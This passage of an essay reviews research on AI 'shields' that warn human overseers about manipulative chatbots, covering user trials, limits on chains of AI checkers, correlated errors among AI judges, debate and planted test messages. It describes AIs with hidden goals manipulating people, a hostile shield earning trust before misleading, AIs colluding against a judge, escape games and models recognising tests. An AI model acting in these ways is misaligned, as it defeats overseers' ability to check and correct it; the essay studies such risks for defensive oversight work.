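Christiano then realised that he and Dai had been discussing different attacks. He had been thinking of attacks on people going about their ordinary business, while Dai had been thinking of attacks on people trying to work out together what is right. Christiano proposed that people could mostly put off working out what is right until the period of rapid technological change was over. In the meantime, they could tell their AIs not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. His main worry was that people might keep arguing online anyway and tell their AIs not to protect them. He also saw a risk that communities might not be able to trust one another again afterwards.

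Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* describes AIs competing on people's behalf while the people take their time deciding what they want. Persuasion makes this separation hard to maintain, because people need to talk to one another to reason well, and those conversations also give them chances to manipulate each other. Christiano says he has no clean answer. He suggests that groups could reason separately for a while, but they might have become hostile by the time they met again.

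In the comments, Dai estimated that bad deliberation could easily waste more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that mistakes the wisest people alive today could avoid would waste 10%, and that mistakes harder to avoid would waste another 10%. He also doubted that people would have time to deliberate at an ordinary human pace. Dai had described a similar hope in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), in which corrigible AIs keep their users safe until somebody solves the philosophical problems. He had written about the corruption of human values partly to show how hard it would be to keep users safe.

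The manager can't wait decades to decide whether to release a research system. But most of what she has to judge is factual, such as whether the system passed its tests, and her company can settle many of the moral questions before an attacker gets involved. If the company has already written down how much risk of an accident it will accept, the shield can defer any message urging her to accept more to a separate meeting, without judging whether the argument is right. This limited postponement leaves the shield mainly with factual claims, which the parity argument handles best.

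### Whose side is the defender on?

If defender and attacker are at parity, a shield could keep up with even a very capable attacker. But in Christiano's model, the AI that estimates X is honestly trying to get it right. An AI with a hidden goal could make the same calculations and report a different number, or correctly identify a manipulative message and pass it on without comment. The parity argument therefore doesn't answer the regress objection, which is that overseers can't verify which kind of AI they have.

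Parity may even make that harder, because it supports the objection's assumption that a shield able to stop a persuasive attacker would be just as persuasive itself. If recognising the most manipulative of 100 messages takes about as much skill as choosing it, a shield that can protect the manager from such a message can also choose one to send her.

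## What have experiments with AI shields found?

Three trials published in 2026 tested software that warned people while they talked to a manipulative chatbot. Each shield could only comment on the conversation, the least power a shield can have, and in each trial at least one kind of warning weakened the attacker's influence. The shields were honest and the attackers were ordinary chatbots, so the results are much more relevant to some parts of the regress objection than to others.

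### Warnings weaken the attacker

Wachowiak and colleagues had 120 people each make four decisions while talking with a chatbot. They decided how much of their computer a coding assistant could read and change, which of two candidates to hire, whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. For each person, the chatbot had a hidden goal in two of the tasks, such as getting the weaker candidate hired, and gave honest help in the other two.

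The attacker got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time when participants had no warden and 30.4% of the time when they had one. The warden cut the attacker's success by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task and 38 in the board task. The reduction in the hiring task was 19 points, which could be due to chance.

Besides warning participants, the warden's notes explained what the broker was doing and suggested how to respond. When a broker kept pushing one of the funds, for example, the warden told a participant that the broker was playing down expected value and advised them to stick to their own calculations.

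Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, measured changes in belief instead of decisions. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about, and the chatbot tried to lead them towards a harmful belief. For instance, it might recommend high-risk choices to someone who asked about managing money.

About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on it tagged each manipulative reply, and participants could click to see which phrase to be wary of, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants with DISARM moved 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, 78% less than the 15.3 points for participants without it.

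The chatbot had to plan its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed the plan, so it never had to detect anything. No real shield could count on seeing such a plan, so the 78% figure is an estimate of what warnings could do if detection worked perfectly. When Smith and colleagues asked a separate language model to label 100 replies, its labels matched those of two human annotators little better than chance, scoring at most 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two humans agreed with each other only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49. But the wardens had no access to the attacker's plans, so a shield can evidently help without identifying every tactic.

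The timing of a warning and the effort it requires may also matter. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten set points, the chatbot used a manipulative technique, such as flattery, a false claim to human memories, or warm praise for a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour. AI Watchdog, an animated dog beside the chat, barked when a separate language model detected one of these techniques. It named the technique and prompted the participant to think again, but gave no verdict.

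The trial compared five groups of 30 people:

| Help that participants received | Share of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions they followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing, after which they wrote an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Immediate warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Immediate warnings they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss produced a statistically significant reduction in how often people chose the worse hotel. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who received these warnings.

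Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected written answers to make immediate warnings more effective. They suggest that writing may use up attention that people need for examining the message, but they haven't tested this. The difference between the two kinds of immediate warning could also be due to chance, and groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the briefings. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that making its manager write a justification under every warning will protect her better.

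### A weak shield can help against a stronger attacker

The warden more than halved the attacker's success even though it was an older and weaker model. This counts against the regress objection's assumption that a shield capable of stopping a persuasive attacker could persuade its overseers of anything.

Wachowiak and colleagues then varied the gap in thousands of simulated conversations, with a language model in place of the person making the decision. They used seven model families, including Claude, GPT and Llama. The strongest model in each family tried to manipulate the weakest, and the warden was as capable as the target, as capable as the attacker, or somewhere in between.

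Attackers succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden, 12.8% with a middling one and 10.8% with a strong one. The weak warden was no more capable than the model it protected, but it achieved nearly nine tenths of the strong warden's reduction. If such a warden is good enough, overseers don't need a shield that could talk them into anything, so that step of the objection fails.

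Two of the 14 simulated scenarios resemble an overseer's work. In one, an AI confined to a secure environment tries to persuade its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access. In the other, a lead researcher presses a safety reviewer to release a model that has three unresolved safety problems. But language models are poor substitutes for people in these roles. In most of the tasks that Wachowiak and colleagues gave to both, the models followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did. The team recommends using the simulations to compare wardens, not to estimate how people would behave.

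The attackers also made the warden's job easier than a determined opponent would. Their general instructions didn't mention a warden, and they couldn't see its notes, so they had little reason to hide what they were doing. Several of the warden's notes describe fairly crude tactics, such as guilt, fear and repeated pushing. A real attacker might know which shield a company uses and practise on a copy until its messages got through. Christiano's parity argument suggests the shield would then need skills closer to the attacker's.

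It remains unclear how much weaker than the persuader a shield can be and still work. The trials can't settle whether a weak shield would help against superhuman persuasion, because two models from the same family differ far less than a 2026 chatbot differs from an AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. All three trials also tested only ordinary members of the public, in conversations of no more than 15 turns. Trained overseers might resist better, but an attacker with months to work on one person might also be more persuasive.

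### Better decisions without more awareness

A shield can help people recognize manipulation themselves or just get them to follow its suggestions. This difference matters for the regress objection because people who only follow warnings are less able to notice when a warning is wrong.

Participants in the Watchdog trial could click a flag on any message they thought was manipulative. Four in five flagged none of the ten manipulative messages. Afterwards they rated how strongly they had felt that manipulation was present, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.1 among people who received the dismissable warnings and 3.5 among people who received no help, a difference that could be chance. The group with dismissable warnings was the best protected and made better decisions than the others, but it did not report more manipulation, even though each person in it had received about 13 warnings.

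Participants may have noticed more techniques than they reported, since clicking a flag took effort and earned them nothing, and the barks may have made them more careful in general. But the results also fit participants treating each bark as a signal to refuse, without thinking further. Noticing a technique did not reliably protect them either. They flagged false claims to human experience more often than any other technique, at 14%, yet went along with 73% of the suggestions that accompanied those claims.

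DISARM, which explained each tactic, did make people trust the chatbot less. Those who used DISARM rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among those who didn't, and they considered its advice more biased. But fewer than one in 20 of their messages questioned the chatbot's motives, and about 40% showed no resistance at all, although some of these came before the first warning.

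This is more awareness than AI Watchdog produced, but it came from the shield. People were right to believe DISARM's tags because the tags came from the attacker's own plan. But they couldn't check this independently, and might have believed false tags just as readily.

Much of a warning's effect may also come from its explanation. In simulations, Wachowiak and colleagues compared wardens that could explain their concerns with wardens that could send only a fixed notice of risk. The attacker's success rate was 23 points lower with full explanations. An overseer might prefer the fixed notice because it gives the shield little room to steer her, but these results suggest she would lose a good deal of protection.

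That comparison used only language models as targets, so it doesn't settle the case for explanations. AI Watchdog changed people's decisions with little more than the name of a technique and a prompt to reflect. In another simulation, telling the target model to be sceptical worked about as well as some wardens and less well than several others. Such an instruction, like a fixed warning, is also much easier to check than a warden's notes.

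People may also come to depend more on a shield as they use it. In a four-week study at the MIT Media Lab, 67 people judged whether news items were real, and were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them. They did not necessarily get better at judging alone, and the MIT Media Lab reports that some got worse the more they used the chatbot. A manager who had relied on a shield for years might become worse at recognising manipulation, which would leave her less able to check the shield or do without it.

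### When the shield is wrong

The warden also led people to make some bad decisions. When the chatbot was honest, participants with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. In the hiring task, the warden tended to mistake ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated an honest broker's interest in the best average return as a possible sign of manipulation and made some participants more worried about the worst case.

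Some of the false alarms did little harm. People who became wary of an honest coding assistant usually offered it a few specific files instead of a whole folder. In the board task, participants talking to an honest colleague chose the better strategy more often if they had a warden.

Whether the protection is worth these mistakes depends on how common manipulation is. The warden prevented about 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and caused about 8.6 in every 100 honest ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, it does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative:

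0.2 × 35 ≈ 0.8 × 8.6

In the main simulations, wardens cut attackers' success by 22.3 points and honest assistants' success by 14.8. If both effects count equally, wardens do more good than harm only when more than about two in five conversations involve an attacker. For most people, the share is surely lower than that. But an overseer's two kinds of mistake are rarely equally bad. If approving a dangerous system is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the threshold from the human trial falls to about one in 40.

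AI Watchdog gave about four false alarms to each person who saw its immediate warnings, so roughly three in ten of its warnings came when the script specified no manipulation. The underlying model's judgments matched the script 92% of the time when the researchers selected it, but only about 80% of the time in the trial. A company that chooses a shield by its test score should expect a similar drop.

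Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report what people chose after ordinary messages, so the warnings may have helped participants tell good suggestions from bad ones, or may have made them reject more suggestions, good or bad. The hotel result fits both explanations, because someone who did the opposite of whatever the chatbot recommended would also have picked the better hotel.

The DISARM trial can't answer this question either, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. There are some signs that distrust spread beyond that chatbot. After the researchers revealed its hidden aim to everyone, people who had used DISARM lost more of their belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind than people who hadn't.

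Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling the Facts*, studied mistakes by introducing them on purpose. Their 34 participants watched two sets of short video clips, some making true claims and others false ones. During one set, they wore a smartwatch that vibrated and displayed a brief correction when a claim was false. The researchers told participants that the watch contained an AI system, but had programmed its responses in advance. They included one mistake for each participant, making the watch either vibrate at a true claim or not respond to a false one. Participants rated their belief in every claim from 1 to 7, before and after watching.

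| | Watch vibrated | Watch stayed still |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | Belief fell by about 1 point (false alarm) | Belief rose by about 1.5 points |
| **False claim** | Belief fell by about 1.5 points | Belief hardly changed (missed claim) |

False alarms led to a fall of 1 point, when there would probably have been a rise of 1.5 points without them. Mistaken warnings influenced people at least as much as correct ones, although this comparison includes only 31 false alarms. One participant described waiting for the "lie detector" to buzz before moving on.

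Missed claims did less damage. People mostly kept their original view instead of taking the watch's silence as proof that a claim was true. One participant with a background in physics wondered why the watch had not responded to a claim about a car that runs on radio waves. This is mildly reassuring about shields that steer people by staying silent, since people who know a subject can sometimes notice what a shield has left out. But there were only 14 missed claims, and the participants heard all of them. If a shield had blocked a claim, they would not have known there was anything to question.

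An older experiment shows that an AI fact-checker can mislead people even when it says it is unsure. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants fact-checks by ChatGPT. The chatbot correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it called only three true, called four false and said it was unsure about 13.

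Overall, the checks didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, but human fact-checks did. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false fell by about 13 percentage points. Belief in the two false headlines it had rated as uncertain rose by about 9 points, perhaps because people expected it to clearly reject a false story. A shield's report that it can't determine whether a message is manipulative might reassure the manager in the same way.

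DeVerna later told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT in the experiment was outdated. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but that could make people more likely to believe the ones that remain.

### None of these shields was hostile

Researchers set up the wardens, the dog, DISARM, the watch and ChatGPT either to give accurate warnings or to make planned mistakes that could be studied. None of these trials used a hostile shield, which would choose its own mistakes. A hostile watch could earn trust with accurate corrections and then vibrate at the one true claim its maker wanted to discredit. At least one participant came to trust the watch used by Gupta and colleagues after checking that its corrections were accurate.

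Poonsiriwong and colleagues see this danger in their own system. They describe a monitor that reframes another AI's messages as "a second layer of persuasion", and warn that a company with different interests could use the same mechanism to steer the people it claims to protect. Their most effective warnings changed people's decisions without making them report more manipulation, so people might not notice if such a monitor started to mislead them. They conclude that independent auditors should examine the monitor as well as the AI it watches. They therefore accept the objection's point that a shield also influences people, but not its claim that nobody could check one.

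Smith and colleagues worry that a system like DISARM, even if it is honest, could become a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings about manipulation make people feel safe enough to keep talking to the manipulator. The best response might be to leave, but their trial couldn't show whether DISARM made people more or less likely to do that, because everyone had to send at least seven messages. An overseer might similarly keep reading a dangerous system's arguments because she believes her shield is handling them. Her company could guard against this with a rule that ends the conversation after a certain number of warnings.

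People who used the warden in the trial rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average, which seems reasonable since it did more good than harm. But nobody rated a bad warden, so there is no score to compare this with. A trial with a hostile shield would test the regress objection more directly.

Researchers could make the comparison using the four tasks that Wachowiak and colleagues designed. They could give some participants a warden with a hidden goal, such as turning them against the candidate an honest consultant prefers, and ask them to rate the warden afterwards. If the hostile warden also scored about 3.9, users' trust would not be evidence that a warden is good. If it scored much lower, ordinary people could evidently detect at least some hostile shields built with today's models.

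Wachowiak and colleagues counted the decisions people made. This method would expose a hostile warden regardless of its ratings, even if all its users trusted it, as long as it misbehaved during the trial.

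## Does adding more AI checkers end the regress?

A company that doubts its shield could add more. It might have a second shield check the first and a third check the second. Or it might have all three read the same messages and hold back anything that any of them flags. Both arrangements can catch mistakes that a single shield would miss, but how much they help depends on whether the shields fail for different reasons.

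### A mathematical limit on chains

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that a chain of AI supervisors can't provide a certain kind of guarantee. The proof builds on Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns questions about what a computer program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer it correctly for every possible program.

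*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the source of the difficulty with a hypothetical AI that pursues its owner's goal while running another program in the background, and switches to a different goal if that program ever finishes. To know whether the AI will stay faithful forever, you have to know whether the background program will finish. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for every program.

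Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to AI that rewrites itself. Suppose the manager's shield is safe today and will change its own code tonight. No procedure can determine, for every such shield, whether the change will keep it safe. A second AI could supervise the shield, but if it is too simple to represent everything the shield might do, it will have blind spots. If it is powerful enough to avoid them and also rewrites itself, nobody can be sure in advance that it will remain a good supervisor. A third AI supervising the second has the same problem. However many AIs are added, nothing certifies the last one, and the assurances from all the others depend on it.

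Li and colleagues derive a similar limit with a shorter argument. Any set of AI checkers, together with the rules for combining their verdicts, could run as one large program, so a chain or committee of checkers can't settle a question that no single program can settle.

Both results concern a method that always gives an answer, is never wrong and covers an unlimited future. The manager needs much less, because she only wants to know about one shield. Similarly, mathematicians prove many statements even though there is no universal recipe for proving them.

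She could also settle for a guarantee that lasts a week. Li and colleagues point out that anyone can check a fixed number of steps in their example by running the system for that long. This may still be impractical. Gumbau Mezquita compares the problem to chess, which has a finite number of positions but far too many for any computer to examine.

A high probability of safety might be enough too. Gumbau Mezquita warns that a changing system can pass every test at every stage and still fail on the first input outside the tests, but the system in that proof is built around a test schedule fixed in advance. If testers draw inputs at random from the messages the shield will handle, the shield can't be built around those inputs, and the testers can estimate how often it fails.

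Finally, the company could choose a shield designed to be checkable. The proof doesn't apply to a system that can make only a few permitted kinds of change to itself, all of which preserve safety. That restriction limits how much a system can improve itself. This would be a serious loss for a research AI but a small one for a shield, because a shield can stay the same for months.

### Checkers that all read the same record

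A second result from Li and colleagues is simpler and matters more in practice. It concerns monitors that read a system's internal record, meaning all the inputs, outputs and logs available to it, to judge whether the system has drifted from its goal. If two runs could leave exactly the same record even though the system drifted in only one of them, a monitor that sees only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help, because each has the same limitation.

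Their example is an invented citation. A bibliography entry with authors, a title, a journal and a year looks the same whether or not the article exists. Rereading the paper therefore can't show whether the article is real, and somebody has to search the literature. Li and colleagues cite an audit which found that, early in 2026, about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that doesn't exist.

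The same thing can happen when an AI acts. In another of their examples, a coding agent has to update a particular service, which it reaches through an alias, a kind of nickname. If a hidden setting makes the alias point to a different service, the agent updates the wrong one, and its code, inputs and replies may all still look correct.

For the manager, the record might be an email saying that the safety team repeated a test last night and the system passed. Ten shields could examine the wording without learning whether anyone ran the test. This argument doesn't depend on how capable the shields are, so it applies equally to simple and superhuman shields.

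This argument has limits. More shields can still help if the record contains a clue that the first one overlooked, such as a date that doesn't fit. They can also use past cases to estimate which emails are more likely to be false. The argument also depends on showing that two such runs are possible for the system in question. When they are, the company needs a check that uses information from outside the record, because another reader of the same record would not be enough.

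### How far can a chain reach?

Neither result rules out a chain of checkers that usually works. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed. In the paper's version, called nested oversight, a weak AI that people trust checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, people trust the stronger AI and use it to check the next, and so on.

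The first checker in this chain can be weak enough for people to examine themselves, which gives the chain a definite starting point, whereas in the regress objection each new checker is as hard to verify as the last. But every check in the chain has to succeed. If each of ten checks succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time.

Engels and colleagues had language models of differing ability play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other. They fitted curves to the results and used the curves to predict how well a chain would do if the final AI were 400 Elo points above the first checker.

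The researchers measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings come from chess, and a 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 10 times in 11.

| Game | The checker's task | Predicted success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AIs is arguing for the right answer | 51.7% |
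| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify the one player who is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, in a story narrated by a third AI | 9.4% |

These figures assume the best number of steps for each game. The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The predicted rates fall further as the gap widens.

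Whether more steps help depends on whether the game favours the checker or the cheat. Suppose that each side's skill at the game rises in step with its general ability, and the final AI is again 400 points above the first checker. The table gives the chain's chance of success in three invented cases, where the game gives a checker an advantage of 0, 400 or 800 points over a cheat of equal ability.

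| Checker's advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

If checking is no easier than cheating, adding checkers makes the chain less reliable, because each one is another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues likewise found that a single checking step is best when the cheat has the advantage. If checking is much easier than cheating, a chain of checkers works well, but a single check works nearly as well. A company would therefore gain more from making its shield's task easier than from adding shields.

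The four games resemble a shield's work only roughly. Wargames comes closest, since the AI may try to manipulate the people around it, but a model acting out an escape in a story may behave quite differently from one that is trying to escape. The researchers also told the models to cheat instead of finding ones that cheated unprompted, and they calculated results for chains from single steps without running a full chain. In a real chain, one failure could make the next more likely.

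### Is it easier to criticise a critique?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about chains. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, they argue that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work, and that each further level is easier still. For example, a mathematical proof may be hard to review, but once a critic has pointed to a suspicious step, a second person can concentrate on checking that step. If this holds in general, the manager could judge the top level of a chain whose lower levels are beyond her.

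They tested the idea on 32 people with university degrees, using 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five kinds of task. Some participants answered the questions. Others saw two of those answers, with the reasoning, and wrote a critique that gave their own answer. In a third stage, participants compared two critiques. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% at the next level. On an English reading test, the four figures were 49%, 58%, 61% and 67%.

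Part of this improvement comes from having more people work on each question. To control for that, Wen and colleagues compared each critique of critiques with a majority vote among ordinary critiques that took about the same total effort. The extra level added about 4 points in mathematics and 0 to 3 points in the other four tasks. With 64 questions per task, one question is worth 1.6 points, so these differences are small.

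The team also had people judge answers and critiques written by AI, on questions where the AI was better than they were. In the test with the larger of two models, people answered 44% of the mathematics questions correctly by themselves, and the AI answered 63% correctly. People's accuracy rose to 69% when they criticised the AI's answers and 70% when they criticised its critiques, then fell to 66% at the next level. This is good evidence that people can improve on an AI that outperforms them, but not that every extra level makes the job easier.

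When AI did all the criticising, the gains were small or absent. If both of the inputs a critic compared were wrong, a longer chain of critics almost never corrected the mistake. In these cases, one model, Gemma 2, recovered the right answer 14% of the time at the first level of criticism, 5% at the second and 3% at the third. The other, Qwen 2.5, did so 1% to 2% of the time at every level.

Nobody in these experiments was trying to deceive the next critic. An attacker's AI could write a critique that draws attention to a harmless step and away from the faulty one. The manager would find it easy to assess and might correctly conclude that the harmless step was fine.

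### Side by side, with the same blind spots

Checkers that work side by side avoid the weakest-link problem, because one success is enough. Suppose each of three shields misses 20% of manipulative messages, and the company holds back any message that at least one of them flags. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8%:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Now suppose that half of each shield's misses come from a blind spot they share, which covers 10% of manipulative messages. All three miss everything in it. Each also misses one in nine of the remaining messages, independently of the others:

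0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

The three shields together now miss about 10%, and a thousand shields would do hardly any better. An attacker who found the shared blind spot could send only messages of that kind, and all of them would get through.

Extra shields also raise more false alarms. If each one independently flags 8% of honest messages, three together flag 22%. The company could require flags from at least two of the three, but if the shields also miss manipulation independently, that would raise the share missed from 0.8% to about 10%.

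*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Each model was compared with models from other developers that had similar scores. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are usually right, so the study measured how much more they agreed than independent models of the same accuracy would.

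The same team found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's written answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled theirs, including models from other families, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A shield that checks a similar shield may be lenient in the same way, without intending to deceive anyone.

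In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how much a panel of nine AI judges is worth. The judges came from seven model families and had to decide how two sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

If judges' errors stayed this correlated, adding more judges would never give the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The right answer was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. By the same measure, though, human annotators were equivalent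 to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three sets of items.

Comparing shields in pairs can hide this danger. Suppose three shields each miss 20% of manipulative messages, and every pair jointly misses 4%, as if they were independent. The share that all three miss could still be anything from zero to 4%. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves the general point and gives an example from 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on just 17 problems. A company should still count the test messages that all its shields miss, as well as measuring how often each pair agrees.

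Disagreement among the shields also won't reliably reveal a problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an error shared by every evaluator shifts their average without making them disagree. If three shields shared such an error, the manager would see all three clear the same message.

Mixing different models helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews experiments with software written by AI. In one, a majority vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models made the software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee variety, since the companies often train on the same public text and build on related models.

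### Shields with opposed aims

A company could instead make its shields compete. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) studied a decision-maker who depends on people who have a stake in the outcome and can hide evidence but can't forge it. Competition between these people doesn't always bring out the truth. But if their interests are sufficiently opposed, whenever she is about to make the wrong decision, one of them gains by showing her the evidence against it. She can then decide well even if she knows little about the subject and isn't very suspicious.

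Adding a second shield would defeat the partial blocking described earlier, in which a shield hid some of the damning test reports. Suppose the manager also has a shield from an insurer that would have to pay for any accident. If the insurer's shield has all the reports, it will show her the ones the first shield hides, and she will approve only the safe systems.

The insurer's shield can do this only if it receives the reports too, since otherwise it has nothing to show her. The two shields must also remain opponents. Engels and colleagues note that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge, and two copies of one model could well share a goal that neither owner intended.

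The manager often has to decide which side's interpretation of the evidence is right, whereas Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the meaning of evidence is clear once someone produces it. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes AI debate for cases where the interpretation is disputed. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case, and a person picks the winner.

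A debate can reduce a large question to one small enough to judge. If one AI says that the 60-page case for release is sound, its opponent can dispute the safety test on page 41, then one step in that test, and finally a single line of a log that the manager can read. She doesn't have to check the other 59 pages. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is part of research into debate rules under which a judge of limited ability provably reaches the right verdict on work too complex to assess directly.

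Debate also weakens the premise that overseers can be persuaded of anything. Even if one message could convince the manager that a system is safe and another that it is unsafe, we can't infer what she will believe after reading both. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) explains that debate works only if true arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. Otherwise, the more skilful debater wins, whichever side it is on.

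Experimental evidence is mixed on whether truth has that advantage. Recchia and colleagues had people answer hard questions with help from an AI they knew was usually right. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but not more accurate overall. In a second study, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the false ones. An overseer who expects her usual shield to be right may likewise trust its rival too little.

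In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates helped human judges, particularly those who were unsure at the start, but did not help weaker AI models in the same role. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about weak judges, at least for the narrower task of grading a stronger model's answers during its training. If AI judges are unreliable, a company can't simply hand the final decision to another AI.

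Over time, true answers may also lose their advantage over false ones, as they nearly did in the experiment described earlier, where language models argued for both. Those models had no opponent to expose false arguments, so a debate might preserve more of the advantage.

Adding judges strengthens whatever tendency they already have. If each of five independent judges sides with the honest shield 60% of the time, the majority does so 68% of the time. If each sides with it 40% of the time, because the dishonest shield argues better, the majority does so 32% of the time.

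## What could check a shield without trusting what it says?

A debate between shields still ends with someone weighing arguments that an AI wrote, so the more persuasive side may win. An outside check avoids this, because its result doesn't depend on what the shield says or lets through. Employers, mathematicians and programmers already use such checks on people and software they can't trust outright. Each check still requires trust in something, such as honest testers or a small piece of software, but that trust may be much easier to justify than trust in a persuasive AI.

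### Planted messages

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) considers how to keep a monitor honest when nobody else can see what he sees. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. He has no reason to count the money if she pays him a fixed wage, but if she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

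Some invented figures show how the payments could work. Suppose Ann takes money one night in ten, and Bob would need $20 to make counting worth the effort. She pays $25 for the right report on an ordinary night and $225 on a night when she took money. If Bob always gives the same report without counting, he averages $22.50, whichever report he chooses. If he counts, he does slightly better, even after allowing for the effort:

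0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $225 − $20 = $25

Similar tests are common. Rahman mentions that airport officials superimpose images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and that police investigators dropped wallets near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in with all the money.

A company could likewise mix test messages, some manipulative and some honest, into those its shield normally handles and record what the shield does with each. It would need to stop any manipulative test message the shield missed from reaching the manager. The record would give overseers evidence from people who knew in advance which messages were manipulative, whereas the regress objection assumes that overseers learn about the shield only from what it sends them.

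Under Ann's deal, Bob loses his wage if he reports a mismatch on a night when she took nothing, even if a waiter has robbed the till. This works in the model because its workers have no reason to cheat once someone is monitoring them. A company can't assume that attackers will stay away, so it should change this rule and score its shield only on the planted messages.

Rahman also has an answer to the regress. Suppose Bob finds a shortcut, such as weighing the coins instead of counting them. Ann can catch him if she can arrange a situation in which the shortcut would give a different report from counting. If the shortcut would never give a different report, it detects missing money just as well as counting does, and nobody needs to stop him. Either way, Ann doesn't need a second monitor to watch Bob.

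This argument works best when testers have only a few situations to arrange, as with a till. But a shield could behave perfectly except when a message contains a certain phrase, and testers might never think of that phrase.

An AI may also respond to the tests differently from Bob. He counts because he wants his wage, but a shield isn't paid, and Kolt's point that AI agents don't care about money by default applies here too. A company could train its shield on the test results, but training changes the shield's behaviour without necessarily making accuracy its goal. The shield might become better at detecting manipulation, or only at recognising tests.

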